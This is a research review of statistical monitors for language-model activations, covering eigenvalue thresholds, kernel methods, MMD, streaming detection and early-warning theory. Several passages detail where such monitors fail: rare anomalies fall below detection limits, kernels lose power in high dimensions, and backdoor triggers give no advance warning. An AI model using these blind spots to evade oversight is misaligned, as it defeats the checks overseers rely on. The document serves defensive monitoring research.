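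Their formula for the best possible test shows that the gain is usually small. If the test raises a false alarm on 5% of normal batches, it would detect 7% of real signals at half the threshold, 11% at 80% and 33% at 99%. The 1% anomaly is at 78% of the threshold with 40,960 inputs, so the best test of this kind would flag about 11% of the batches that contain it.

Detection can be easier when the noise variance differs greatly between directions, as it does in real activations. Dobriban (2016), in *Sharp detection in PCA under correlations*, derives the best test among those that apply a function to each eigenvalue and add up the results. The log-determinant is a score of this type, but the logarithm is usually not the best function. In simulations, the best test had substantial power to detect signals below the threshold when the noise variances were widely spread. However, it requires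 the true spectrum of normal data, which a developer would have to estimate.

### How real activations break the assumptions

The formulas assume inputs are independent. Johnstone and Paul note that observations are often correlated in practice, as in time series, and tokens from the same text are likely to be correlated too. As an extreme case, suppose a batch of 40,960 activations contains 20,480 distinct ones, each appearing twice. Its covariance matrix is the same as that of the 20,480 alone, so γ is really 0.2 and the noise reaches 2.09. A monitor with a threshold of 1.734 would raise an alarm on essentially every normal batch. The smallest detectable θ would also rise from 0.32 to 0.45.

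They also assume that normal activations vary equally in every direction. Gupta (2026) applies the threshold mainly to the weight changes made by fine-tuning, and explains in *The Spectral Geometry of Misalignment* why this assumption fails for activations. Even before fine-tuning, a few directions dominate the covariance of a language model's activations, and a few coordinates have unusually large variance. Both produce large eigenvalues when nothing is wrong. This matters less for Ettori's monitor, EigenTrack, because it does not use the Marchenko–Pastur range as a fixed limit.

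Unequal variances also change the range of the noise eigenvalues. In an example from Johnstone and Paul, the true eigenvalues are evenly spaced between 5 and 25, but the sample eigenvalues run from less than 1 to more than 50. *The eigenvalues and eigenvectors of finite, low rank perturbations* (2009) proves that a detectability threshold still exists for many other noise spectra, but its value depends on the whole spectrum and is no longer simply √γ. Dobriban warns that tests that assume equal variances can lead to false discoveries when the variances differ.

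The third problem is heavy tails, meaning occasional extreme values. If one activation out of 40,960 is ten times as long as the rest, its squared length is about 409,600. This adds 10 to the variance along its direction, so the top eigenvalue is at least 10, far above the noise limit of 1.73. The very long activations that many language models produce for the first token would have a much larger effect.

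### What whitening and a simulated null restore

Whitening with trusted data makes the normal variances equal again, but the developer has to estimate the trusted covariance, which adds noise of its own. Nadakuditi and Silverstein require more trusted samples than dimensions. Wang and Yao (2015), in *Extreme eigenvalues of large-dimensional spiked Fisher matrices with application*, give the resulting threshold for data that need not be Gaussian. If c is the dimension divided by the number of new inputs, and y is the dimension divided by the number of trusted inputs, then the variance after whitening, 1 + θ, must exceed

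(1 + √(c + y − cy)) / (1 − y)

The table applies this to 40,960 new inputs in 4,096 dimensions, with θ measured relative to the normal variance in the anomaly's direction.

| Trusted inputs | θ must exceed |
|---|---|
| Unlimited | 0.32 |
| 409,600 | 0.34 |
| 40,960 | 0.60 |
| 5,000 | 9.6 |

Having slightly more trusted inputs than dimensions is therefore not enough. To detect the anomaly that affects 1% of inputs, a developer with equal numbers of trusted and new inputs would need about 171,000 of each. A developer who knew the normal covariance exactly would need 67,000 new inputs.

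Whitening does not make tokens independent or remove heavy tails. A developer can account for both problems with a simulated null, a collection of scores from batches that contain no anomaly. Gupta builds one for weight changes by shuffling the entries of the matrix, which destroys any pattern among them. Shuffling activations in the same way would also destroy the correlations that normal activations have, so ordinary batches could look anomalous. For activations, it is better to compute the top eigenvalue of many batches of trusted data, each the same size as the batches the monitor will score, and set the threshold at the value that 5% of these eigenvalues exceed. Sampling whole texts rather than individual tokens preserves the correlation between tokens.

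These batches need to be separate from the data used for whitening. Whitening a dataset with its own covariance makes every eigenvalue exactly 1, whereas the eigenvalues of new noise can reach about 2.5 when there are 40,960 trusted and 40,960 new inputs. A threshold set on the whitening data would therefore trigger an alarm on every normal batch.

A simulated null makes the false-alarm rate reliable as long as future normal inputs resemble the trusted ones, but it does not make the monitor more sensitive. If correlated tokens or heavy tails raise the noise eigenvalues, the threshold rises with them, and the monitor still misses weaker anomalies.

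## What do kernel monitors add?

The spectral scores in the previous sections depend only on the mean and covariance of the activations, so they cannot detect a change that leaves both the same, however many inputs they are computed from. A kernel monitor can detect some of these changes because it compares inputs in pairs, using a similarity function that the developer chooses. How much the monitor adds to the spectral scores depends heavily on that function, and the simplest one adds nothing.

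### A linear kernel repeats the covariance matrix

The simplest similarity between two activations is their dot product: multiply matching coordinates and add up the results. This is the linear kernel. In the toy matrix from the first section, subtracting the mean of (5, 3) leaves the four inputs at (2, 2), (−2, −2), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Their dot products form this kernel matrix:

| | A | B | C | D |
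|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | −8 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| D | 0 | 0 | −2 | 2 |

Its eigenvalues are 16, 4, 0 and 0. The non-zero ones are the covariance matrix's eigenvalues, 4 and 1, multiplied by the number of inputs, 4.

This match holds for any data, and the earlier shortcut for scoring a single text with little compute relies on it. If X is the centred activation matrix with n rows, the covariance matrix is XᵀX/n and the linear kernel matrix is XXᵀ. An eigenvector v of the covariance matrix with nonzero eigenvalue λ satisfies XᵀXv = nλv. Multiplying both sides by X gives XXᵀ(Xv) = nλ(Xv), so Xv is an eigenvector of the kernel matrix with eigenvalue nλ. Each direction therefore has the same share of the variance in both matrices, so the entropy and effective rank are also the same.

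### What a Gaussian kernel can detect

The most common non-linear choice is the Gaussian kernel,

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

where the bandwidth σ sets how quickly the similarity falls from 1 towards 0 as two activations move apart.

Suppose the activity along one direction normally follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. In an unusual state, it takes only the values −1 and 1, equally often. The mean and variance are unchanged, so a spectral monitor detects no difference. With a bandwidth of 1, the average Gaussian similarity is 0.577 between two normal inputs, 0.568 between two unusual ones, and 0.551 between one of each. A kernel monitor can detect the change because inputs are less similar on average across the two states than within either.

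This works because the Gaussian kernel depends on every power of the coordinates, not just the first two. *Adaptive online kernel changepoint detection* (Jiang and Bodenham, 2026) notes that this kernel is "characteristic", meaning its average similarities can distinguish any two distributions, given unlimited data.

### Kernel principal component analysis

Ordinary principal component analysis (PCA) can score a single input by its reconstruction error. The monitor keeps the few directions in which trusted data vary most, projects a new activation onto them, and measures how much of the activation the projection loses. In the toy example, keeping only the rising diagonal reproduces input A exactly, so its error is 0. The point (7, 1) lies entirely off that diagonal and has an error of 2.8.

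This fails if normal data lie on a curve. If normal activations form a ring, both directions have high variance and the monitor has to keep both. An activation at the centre of the ring then has no reconstruction error, and its Mahalanobis distance is zero too, although no normal input is anywhere near it. Kernel PCA deals with such cases by transforming the data first:

1. Map each trusted activation z to a longer list of numbers Φ(z), chosen so that the dot product of two mapped lists equals their kernel similarity.
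2. Compute the mean μ and covariance matrix of the mapped lists, and keep the eigenvectors U with the largest eigenvalues.
3. Map the new activation, subtract μ, and project the result onto those eigenvectors.
4. Score the input by what the projection loses, ‖(Φ(z) − μ) − UUᵀ(Φ(z) − μ)‖.
5. Raise an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold set on held-out trusted data.

For a Gaussian kernel, the vector Φ(z) is infinitely long. An exact calculation can avoid computing it by using a matrix of similarities between all pairs of trusted inputs, but for the 1.28 million training images in ImageNet, a standard image collection, that matrix would have 1.6 trillion entries. The usual shortcut is random Fourier features, which replace Φ(z) with a vector of a few thousand cosines of randomly weighted sums of z's coordinates. The dot products of these shorter vectors approximate the Gaussian similarity.

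### Why the usual kernel failed

Fang, Tao and colleagues tested several kernels in *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024). They used an image classifier trained on ImageNet and tried to detect images from four other collections (plants and animals, scenes, places, and textures). The table gives averages over the four collections. The detection rate is measured at a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of normal images.

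| Kernel | Detection rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary PCA) | 15.6% | 0.575 |
| Gaussian | 5.1% | 0.506 |
| Laplacian | 5.2% | 0.502 |
| Polynomial | 3.1% | 0.472 |
| Cosine | 41.6% | 0.839 |
| Cosine, then polynomial | 32.0% | 0.780 |
| Cosine, then Laplacian | 37.5% | 0.806 |
| Cosine, then Gaussian | 51.4% | 0.875 |

The Gaussian kernel alone did no better than flagging images at random. The researchers attribute this to the lengths of the activations, which differ between normal and novel images. In a follow-up, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) explain that PCA subtracts the mean of the normal data from every input, which is the wrong centre for activations of a different length. The cosine kernel removes the problem by scaling every activation to length 1.

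The bandwidth probably also contributed to the failure. According to the 2024 paper, a very wide Gaussian kernel behaves like ordinary PCA, while a very narrow one makes all inputs look equally unrelated. Ordinary PCA reached an AUROC of 0.878 on the textures, so a wide enough Gaussian kernel should have scored close to that. The Gaussian kernel tested scored 0.508, which suggests that its bandwidth was too narrow for activations that had not been rescaled.

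Most of the improvement came from rescaling activations to length 1. The cosine kernel, which is ordinary PCA on these rescaled activations, raised the detection rate by 26 percentage points, and adding the Gaussian kernel raised it by another 10. The gain from the Gaussian kernel was smaller still in combination with ReAct, an existing detector that clips unusually large activation values. ReAct detected 82.3% of novel images with the cosine-Gaussian score and 81.3% with an ordinary PCA error divided by the activation's length. A developer should therefore try rescaling before trying a non-linear kernel.

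The averages also combine very different detection rates. The cosine-Gaussian kernel detected 91% of the textures but only 27% of the images of places, which look more like ImageNet photographs.

Random features make kernel PCA fast and compact. It took 0.086 milliseconds per image and 29 MiB of storage, whereas searching for the nearest training image took about 16 milliseconds and 20 GiB. The 2025 paper replaces the random features with similarities to the training images on which the classifier is least confident. Fang and colleagues report that this improves detection further and approximates the exact calculation more closely.

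### Comparing two batches with MMD

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far a current batch of inputs differs from a reference batch. It compares the average similarity within each batch with the average similarity between them:

MMD² = mean k(x, x′) + mean k(y, y′) − 2 × mean k(x, y)

Here x and x′ come from the reference batch, and y and y′ come from the current batch. The version below includes each point's similarity with itself.

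In a small example, the reference batch contains the points 0 and 1, the current batch contains 3 and 4, and the Gaussian kernel has bandwidth 1. Within the reference batch, two of the four similarities are 1 and two are 0.607, so the average is 0.803. The current batch has the same average. The distances between the batches are 3, 4, 2 and 3, which give an average similarity of 0.0395. The squared MMD is therefore 0.803 + 0.803 − 2 × 0.0395, or about 1.53.

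| Bandwidth | Current points 3 and 4 | Current points 0.5 and 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.53 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 0.0009 | 0.00003 |

With a bandwidth σ of 0.1, each point resembles only itself, so the score is the same for a distant batch and one that overlaps the reference. With a bandwidth of 100, all points look almost identical, so the Gaussian kernel compares only the batch means, and the score reduces to their squared difference divided by σ², here 9/10,000.

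Most researchers choose the bandwidth, σ, with the median heuristic. In Jiang and Bodenham's version, σ² is half the median squared distance between pairs of points, so the points 0, 1, 3 and 4 give a bandwidth of 1.8. The heuristic has little theory behind it. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014), in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, found that it worked best for detecting a shift between two Gaussian distributions, but larger bandwidths worked better for two shifted Laplace distributions, which have heavier tails.

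A score of 1.53 has no meaning until the developer knows what scores are normal. A permutation test finds out by shuffling:

1. Compute the squared MMD between the two batches.
2. Pool all the inputs, shuffle them, split them into two groups of the original sizes, and compute the score again.
3. Repeat this many times.
4. Raise an alarm if the real score is higher than 95% of the shuffled ones.

The shuffled scores show what chance alone would produce if the two batches came from the same distribution. As with the simulated null, a developer who works with tokens should shuffle whole texts.

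Four points are too few for this test. There are only three ways to split them into two pairs, and these give squared MMDs of 1.53, 0.45 and 0.34. The real split scores highest, but a random split would match it one time in three, so the p-value cannot be lower than 1/3. With four points in each batch there are 35 splits, so the p-value can be as low as 0.029.

MMD cannot identify which input is unusual, so it suits problems that show up only across a whole window of inputs, such as the attacks in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*.

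Researchers have also measured MMD on language model activations. *Hopscotch* (2025) disabled some of the attention blocks, which move information between tokens, in Llama 3.1 8B and compared activations before and after. The MMD was 0.26 at layer 19 and 0.62 at layer 28. Rescaling the remaining parts to compensate reduced these values to 0.11 and 0.40. So MMD can reflect damage inside a model, although this experiment set no threshold and did not measure how often false alarms occur. *MMD-Flagger* (2025), which uses MMD to look for hallucinations, compared Gaussian and linear kernels on last-token activations. The Gaussian kernel had a higher AUROC than the linear one on two models and a lower AUROC on a third.

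### Monitoring a stream

A monitor that repeats a 5% test on every new batch will soon raise a false alarm. Sequential methods therefore use the average run length, the expected time until the first false alarm when nothing has changed. The developer chooses a run length, finds the threshold that produces it, and tries to minimise the detection delay, the time between a change and the alarm.

A monitor with an average run length of 500 steps will often raise a false alarm before step 500. If a false alarm is equally likely at every step, 18% of normal streams will have one within 100 steps and 63% within 500. If each step is one token, the monitor will raise about 2,000 false alarms a day on a model that writes a million tokens a day.

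*Scan B-Statistic for Kernel Change-Point Detection* (2015) set out a standard kernel method, and Wei and Xie (2022), in *Online Kernel CUSUM for Change-Point Detection*, describe how it works on a stream:

1. Draw several blocks of B inputs from the trusted data.
2. Take the most recent B inputs from the stream.
3. Compute the squared MMD between the recent block and each trusted block, and average the results.
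4. Divide by the standard deviation that this average has when nothing has changed.
5. Raise an alarm if the result exceeds the threshold. Otherwise, wait for the next input and repeat from step 2.

The fixed block size weakens the signal shortly after a change, when most of the recent block still consists of normal inputs. Wei and Xie compute the score for every block size from 2 up to a limit and use the highest, so that one of the blocks is likely to contain only inputs from after the change. They show that the limit needs to grow only with the logarithm of the average number of steps between false alarms. Going from one false alarm per 500 steps to one per million therefore requires a limit only about 2.2 times as large.

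Developers can set the threshold with a formula, as Wei and Xie do, or by simulation. Jiang and Bodenham simulated streams to set thresholds for four methods, aiming for an average run length of about 500. They then changed the data after 100 observations. Their method, OKAFF, keeps a running average of the mapped inputs and discounts old data faster when new inputs stop resembling it.

| Method | Streams with a false alarm before the change | Mean delay, shift in the mean | Mean delay, variance falls to 0.3 |
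|---|---|---|---|
| OKAFF | 5–7% | 9 | 13 |
| Online RFF MMD | 9–11% | 4 | 25 |
| MMDEW | 10–17% | 179 | 671 |
| NEWMA | 38–41% | 764 | 861 |

All four methods had nearly the same average run length, but the share of streams with an early false alarm ranged from 5% to 41%. Average run length doesn't show whether false alarms are spread out or bunched near the start, so a developer should check both the average and the share of early false alarms. NEWMA compares a short-memory average with a long-memory one, and Jiang and Bodenham say it does badly with only 50 observations to settle, which is all it had here. No method was fastest for every type of change.

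These methods raise an alarm some time after the activations change, and this delay also limits early warning. The lead time is the time between the change and the harmful event, minus the delay.

### Why the advantage shrinks in high dimensions

Jiang and Bodenham's table comes from data with 20 dimensions. In a layer with thousands of dimensions, a Gaussian kernel can lose most of its advantage over a linear kernel.

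Two noise inputs in 4,096 dimensions have a squared distance of about 8,192, with a standard deviation of only 181. The median heuristic gives a bandwidth of about 64, so almost every pair has a similarity between 0.35 and 0.38. Over this range the Gaussian curve is nearly straight, so the kernel behaves like a linear one. El Karoui (2010) proved in *The spectrum of kernel random matrices* that this happens for a broad class of kernels, and called the problem "essentially linear" in high dimensions.

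MMD can recover the non-linear information, but it needs many more inputs. Yan and Zhang (2022) worked out in *Kernel Two-Sample Tests in High Dimension* what MMD can detect as the dimension d and the number of inputs grow together. If the number of inputs grows more slowly than √d, MMD detects only differences in the mean and the total variance. If it grows more slowly than d^1.5, MMD mainly detects differences in means and covariances, which a spectral monitor can already detect. For 4,096 dimensions, √d is 64 and d^1.5 is about 262,000. These are growth rates, not exact limits, so the numbers only indicate the scale.

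Suppose that in the earlier bell-curve example, the direction that switches to −1 and 1 is one of 4,096, and the others remain pure noise. With the median bandwidth, each batch would need more than ten trillion inputs for the expected signal to equal one standard deviation of the noise in the score.

MMD does better when the mean moves. In the previous section's example, 1% of inputs shift by 5 standard deviations in the same direction. At a 5% false-alarm rate, MMD would need about 119,000 inputs per batch to detect this half the time, while the top eigenvalue needed about 171,000. But comparing the two batch means directly would work just as well. If half the anomalous inputs shifted the opposite way, the mean would stay the same and MMD would need about 26 million inputs per batch, while the top eigenvalue would still need about 171,000.

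Reddi and colleagues explain why many researchers expected kernel tests to cope with high dimensions. The error in estimating MMD does not depend on the dimension, although the MMD itself does. Some earlier experiments also shifted every coordinate, which makes the two distributions easier to tell apart as the dimension grows. When Reddi and colleagues held the overall difference between the distributions constant, detection worsened as the dimension grew, at every bandwidth they tried.

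These results are less discouraging for real activations because Yan and Zhang assume that no direction's variance grows with the dimension, whereas in language models a few directions dominate. Data that vary mostly in a few directions behave more like low-dimensional data, so a kernel may still detect non-linear structure in them. In the ImageNet experiment, the Gaussian kernel still helped after rescaling, even though each activation had 2,048 numbers. *Two Sample Testing in High Dimension via Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (2021) proves that MMD can have high power when the dimension is only moderately high.

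Another option is a kernel designed for high dimensions. *High-Dimensional Robust Change-Point Detection via Angular Kernel Statistics* (2026) uses one to monitor a stream in windows of only ten observations. The method detected changes quickly when the differences in individual coordinates added up to a strong signal, so subtle changes in a few coordinates remain hard to detect.

### The neural tangent kernel

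The neural tangent kernel is a different object from the activation kernels above. It compares gradients, which describe how the network's output would change if each of its parameters changed slightly. For a network with output f and parameters θ, the similarity between two inputs is

k(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

where ∇ means the gradient with respect to θ. A large value means that a small training step on one input would also change the output for the other. An activation kernel measures whether the network represents two inputs alike, while the neural tangent kernel measures whether it would learn from them alike.

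If a network's output is a weighted sum of its final activations, the gradient of the output with respect to those weights is the vector of final activations. The last layer's contribution to the neural tangent kernel is therefore the linear kernel of those activations. Earlier layers add terms that the final activations do not determine.

A monitor built on the neural tangent kernel would need much more computation. A full gradient in Llama 3.1 8B has about 8 billion numbers, compared with 4,096 in an activation vector from one layer, and computing it requires a backward pass through the network. Fang and colleagues list some existing detectors that score an input by the size of its gradient. If the gradient is of the network's output, its squared size is the input's similarity to itself under the neural tangent kernel. Such a score ignores similarities between different inputs, which a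 kernel monitor would use to compare a new input with trusted data.

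## Why might a spectrum change before behaviour does?

There are two arguments for expecting a model's internal state to change before its behaviour does. One comes from ecology and physics, where theory predicts that some systems fluctuate more as they approach a sudden change. The other, simpler argument is that a network may form an internal feature some time before that feature affects its output.

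### Slow recovery near a tipping point

A critical transition is an abrupt shift to a different state after a small change in conditions. A shallow lake, for example, can stay clear as it takes in more and more nutrients, then suddenly turn murky. In the standard model, the changing conditions gradually weaken the forces that return the system to its usual state, and at the tipping point that state disappears. As the system approaches that point, it takes longer and longer to recover from small disturbances. Ecologists call this critical slowing down.

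The simplest version has one variable x, which returns to zero at recovery rate r while random disturbances of strength σ push it around:

dx = −r x dt + σ dW

Here dW is random noise. The variance of x settles at σ²/(2r), and the correlation between values one time unit apart is e^(−r).

| | r = 1 | r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to recover halfway | 0.7 | 6.9 |
| Variance, with σ = 1 | 0.5 | 5 |
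| Correlation one time unit apart | 0.37 | 0.90 |

Rising variance and rising correlation are therefore the classic warning signs. But slow recovery also makes the variance harder to measure, because successive observations largely repeat each other. With 100 observations one time unit apart, the standard error of the variance is about 16% of its value when the recovery rate r is 1 and 45% when r is 0.1.

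### Why the top eigenvalue rises

A system with many variables can have a different recovery rate in each direction. Suppose three directions have rates of 1, 2 and 4 and receive equal noise, with σ² = 2. Their variances are 1, 0.5 and 0.25. If the slowest rate falls from 1 to 0.1, the variance in that direction grows from 1 to 10 and the others stay the same. That direction's share of the total variance rises from 57% to 93%, and the normalised spectral entropy falls from 0.87 to 0.27.

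Chen, O'Dea and colleagues (2019), in *Eigenvalues of the covariance matrix as early warning signals for critical transitions*, prove that the top eigenvalue comes to dominate in this way if only one direction is losing stability and the noise is not concentrated in one place. They simulated three ecosystems on a grid of 400 cells and computed the covariance matrix over a sliding window of 1,000 time points. The top eigenvalue and its dominance over the others both rose as each ecosystem approached its tipping point. In a control simulation where conditions changed but there was no tipping point, the top eigenvalue stayed level.

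A direction's share of the total variance is a weaker signal in a large layer. If 4,096 directions start with equal variance and one grows tenfold, its share is still only 0.24%, so the entropy barely changes. Tracking the top eigenvalue itself would work better.

Even the top eigenvalue may not be the best indicator. Yu, MacLaren and Masuda (2025), in *Using covariance of node states to design early warning signals*, simulated four kinds of dynamics on 23 networks and scored each indicator by Kendall's τ, which measures how consistently it rises as the tipping point approaches (1 means it rises at every step). Averaging all the variances and covariances among five randomly chosen nodes, instead of the variances alone, lowered τ by 0.12 to 0.15 for three kinds of dynamics and by 0.03 for the fourth. The top eigenvalue also performed worse than the averaged variances.

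Sampling error helps explain this. With 100 samples, the standard error of a variance is about 14% of its value. Yu and colleagues' formula gives a standard error of about 51% for the covariance of two nodes with a correlation of 0.2. The researchers did not optimise the choice of nodes, so a selected set of covariances might do better. For activations, the average variance over all coordinates is the sum of the eigenvalues divided by their number. This simple score is worth including in developers' comparisons.

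### Transitions without warnings, and warnings without transitions

These signs require a gradual approach to a tipping point at which recovery slows to a stop. The system must also stay nearly stationary for long enough to estimate its variance. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026), in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, give 30 to 50 observations per window as a minimum. They describe three kinds of transition that critical slowing down does not precede:

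| Cause | What happens |
|---|---|
| Sudden shock | One large disturbance pushes a stable system into another state |
| Chance jump | Ordinary random disturbances happen to carry a stable system across the boundary |
| Fast parameter change | Conditions change faster than the system can follow, though it would have survived a slower change |

Some gradual transitions also lack the usual warning signs. *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) describes a model of a chaotic prey population whose variance falls before it collapses. *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning* (Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos, 2013) uses a fishery model with young prey, adult prey and predators to show that the signs can be absent because of the directions of the system's eigenvectors. In reply, *Which System Variables Carry Robust Early Signs of Upcoming Phase Transition?* (Negahbani,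 Steyn-Ross and colleagues, 2016) reports that the predators do fluctuate more, but only close to the tipping point. A warning that late might not help a fishery manager.

The signs can also appear when no transition is coming. If the noise strength σ doubles while r stays at 1, the variance quadruples although the system is as stable as before. The correlation stays at 0.37, so checking both signs can reveal this kind of false alarm. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identify classes of systems that always produce warning signs without a critical transition.

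A strong upward trend in variance is therefore poor evidence of an approaching tipping point. *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone* (Masuda, 2026) simulated a system with steadily growing noise and no tipping point. Its variance had an average τ of 0.87, higher than in any of the seven set-ups with one. Masuda proposes a stricter test, which raises an alarm only if an accelerating curve fits the variance much better than a straight line does. It detected 93% to 100% of the approaching transitions and raised no false alarms in 200 runs without one. In half of those 200 runs, the variance rose in a straight line, the pattern the test is designed to reject. Masuda did not try the test on real data, because there is little experimental evidence that variance follows the predicted curve near real tipping points.

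### How often the warning is false

Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, measured error rates under conditions that favoured the theory. They started with three records: a simulated population heading for collapse (40 points), an experiment that drove water fleas towards a crash (16 points), and an Antarctic ice core covering the end of a glaciation (121 points). For each record, they:

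1. Fitted one model in which the system stays stable and another in which it steadily approaches a tipping point.
2. Simulated 500 series from each model.
3. Computed the variance of each series in a sliding window half its length, and measured the trend with Kendall's τ.
4. Counted how many series from each model would raise an alarm at every possible threshold.

They tested a second indicator, which fits both models to a series and compares how well each explains it. The false alarms below are counted per stable series.

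| Record | False alarms at 90% detection, variance trend | False alarms at 90% detection, model comparison | Detection at 5% false alarms, variance trend | Detection at 5% false alarms, model comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 49% | 55% | 25% | 61% |
| Water fleas | 81% | 35% | 5.0% | 34% |
| Ice core | 93% | 0% | 5.4% | 100% |

Using the variance trend to catch 90% of the approaching transitions in the ice-core simulations meant also flagging 93% of the stable series, which is slightly worse than flagging series at random. The model comparison made no errors on the same simulations, so the data contained information that the variance trend did not capture. But the series came from the two models being compared, an advantage that a real monitor would not have.

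### The prosecutor's fallacy

Researchers often test a warning sign by checking whether it appeared before past collapses. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) explains why this is misleading. In a criminal trial, a prosecutor may show that an innocent person would be very unlikely to match a witness's description. But in a large city several innocent people may match it, so a match does not mean the accused is probably guilty.

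The researchers simulated populations under constant conditions, so none approached a tipping point, but 266 collapsed by chance. Just before collapse, variance and correlation were more likely to be rising in these populations than in the full set of simulations. Anyone who studied only the collapses could have concluded that these rises had predicted them.

This happens because a population at a low level tends to recover, so it collapses only if a run of losses brings it down quickly, before it can recover. Such a run looks highly correlated and increases the variance of the window that contains it.

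The ecologist John Drake suggested that researchers could use this pattern to forecast chance collapses. In reply, Boettiger and Hastings (2013), in *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions*, simulated a system with only one stable state, so it could not collapse. The same pattern appeared before any unusually large fluctuation. The pattern is a sign that a large excursion is under way, and most systems in that position will return to normal.

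Researchers can easily make the same mistake with neural networks. They might collect only failed training runs, notice that a spectral score rose before each failure, and report it as an early warning. A fair test applies the same threshold to every run, including those that finished normally. Ecologists cannot repeat a past event such as an ice age, but AI researchers can repeat a small training run many times, so they are better placed to do this test.

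### Does training a neural network meet the conditions?

During training, the system's state is the set of weights, and the random choice of training examples supplies the noise. *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (2026) gives the recovery rule for gradient descent, the basic training method. Each step multiplies a small disturbance by

1 − ηλ

where η is the learning rate, or step size, and λ is the curvature of the loss in the direction of the disturbance. Recovery fails when ηλ exceeds 2.

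A disturbance disappears in one step at ηλ = 1, but at ηλ = 1.9 it changes sign at every step and shrinks by only 10% each time. With the same amount of noise added at each step, the variance is 5.3 times as large as at ηλ = 1, and the correlation between successive steps is −0.9. *Predicting discrete-time bifurcations with deep learning* (2023) confirms in simulations that variance rises and one-step correlation falls before a system starts to alternate between two values. A monitor that flags only a rise in correlation would miss this instability.

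The larger problem is that networks often train close to this limit without failing. According to *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026), a large part of training takes place there. When the curvature exceeds the limit, the weights oscillate, which pushes the curvature back down. Large, slowly fading fluctuations can therefore be normal for much of a run, and an alarm based on them would keep going off.

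Changes to the training settings can also look like a warning. When the learning rate is well below the limit, doubling it roughly doubles the variance of the weights, because each noisy step is twice as large. The weights are also rarely close to stationary, because training is meant to move them. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) repeats a caution that deep learning operates far from equilibrium, so "phase transition" is a metaphor when applied to it.

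*Emergent Slow Thinking in LLMs as Inverse Tree Freezing* (2025) takes the comparison more literally. In its model of reasoning training, accuracy on individual problems jumps suddenly and fluctuates most during the jump, so the peak in fluctuations would indicate a transition already under way. The peak may also be partly arithmetic, because the variance of a right-or-wrong outcome with success rate p is p(1 − p), which is highest when p is 50%, however gradually the model learns.

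Most spectral monitors also don't measure what the theory describes, which is how one system fluctuates over time. Truong and colleagues' entropy, for example, measures how activations differ between inputs at a single point in training, and critical slowing down could leave that unchanged. To look for slowing down, a researcher would have to record activations for the same inputs over many nearby training steps and remove the overall trend. A more direct test would be to disturb the weights slightly at successive checkpoints and time the recovery. There appears to be no published test of this kind on neural networks.

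The theory fits a single prompt even less well. A backdoor trigger puts the model into its abnormal state at once, as a sudden shock would, so critical slowing down gives no reason to expect a warning before the trigger arrives.

### Features may form before they affect outputs

The second argument, which does not assume a tipping point, is that training can strengthen an internal feature gradually while the model's answers stay the same. Suppose a model always gives whichever of two answers has the higher score. If the new answer's score rises from 4 below the old one's to 1 below, its probability rises from 2% to 27%, but the model keeps giving the old answer until the new one's score is higher.

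Whether a spectral monitor detects the feature before behaviour changes depends on how many inputs contain it. In the earlier example of 40,960 inputs in 4,096 dimensions with equal noise, extra variance must exceed 0.32 to affect the top eigenvalue. If half the inputs contain the feature, it becomes detectable when it shifts their activations by about 1.1 standard deviations. If only 1% contain it, the shift must reach about 5.7. If behaviour changed at a shift of 3, the monitor could detect the common feature before the change but the rare one only afterwards.

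Truong and colleagues found that entropy fell before small models suddenly generalised, which is consistent with this argument. In the two-answer example, however, a developer who knew which answer to look for might get the warning more easily by tracking that answer's probability. A spectral monitor would be more useful when nobody knows what the new behaviour will be.

A warning also has less lead time while a model is answering a prompt than during training. A feature that forms in one layer can affect the next token, so the lead time may be zero unless the behaviour takes many tokens to unfold. During training, the spectrum could change many steps before behaviour does, but a network also forms harmless features throughout training, and these can change the spectrum in the same way.

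## How are false alarms, missed events and lead time measured?

Even if a model's spectrum changes before its behaviour does, a warning is useful only if an operator can realistically act on it. That depends on how rare the event is, how often the monitor checks, and how much time the alarm leaves to respond, none of which AUROC reflects.

### Rare events and precision

Suppose a monitor has a detection rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, and one answer in 10,000 is harmful. Of a million answers, 100 are harmful, and the monitor flags 95 of them. It also flags about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are real.

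In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) argued that because break-ins are rare, programs that look for them in computer logs need very low false-alarm rates to be useful. The paper's example is a small network that writes a million log records a day, 20 of them left by intruders. Even a program that caught all 20 would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 records for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real, and Axelsson expected security staff to stop paying attention to the alarms.

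In the first example, raising the detection rate from 95% to 100% lifts precision only from 0.94% to 0.99%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% lifts it to 8.7%. But a stricter threshold also makes the monitor miss more events. The table shows this trade-off for a monitor with an AUROC of 0.972, assuming that scores for normal and harmful cases follow bell-shaped distributions of equal width.

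| False-alarm rate | Detection rate | Precision, one event in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 85% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 65% | 0.6% |
| 0.1% | 35% | 3% |
| 0.01% | 15% | 13% |

Some papers therefore report AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve. "Recall" is another name for the detection rate, and AUPRC is roughly the average precision over all detection rates. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores the share of cases that are real events. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* describes a classifier that finds half of the positive cases. Its positive predictions are right 75% of the time when positives and negatives are equally common, but only 25% of the time when positives are rare.

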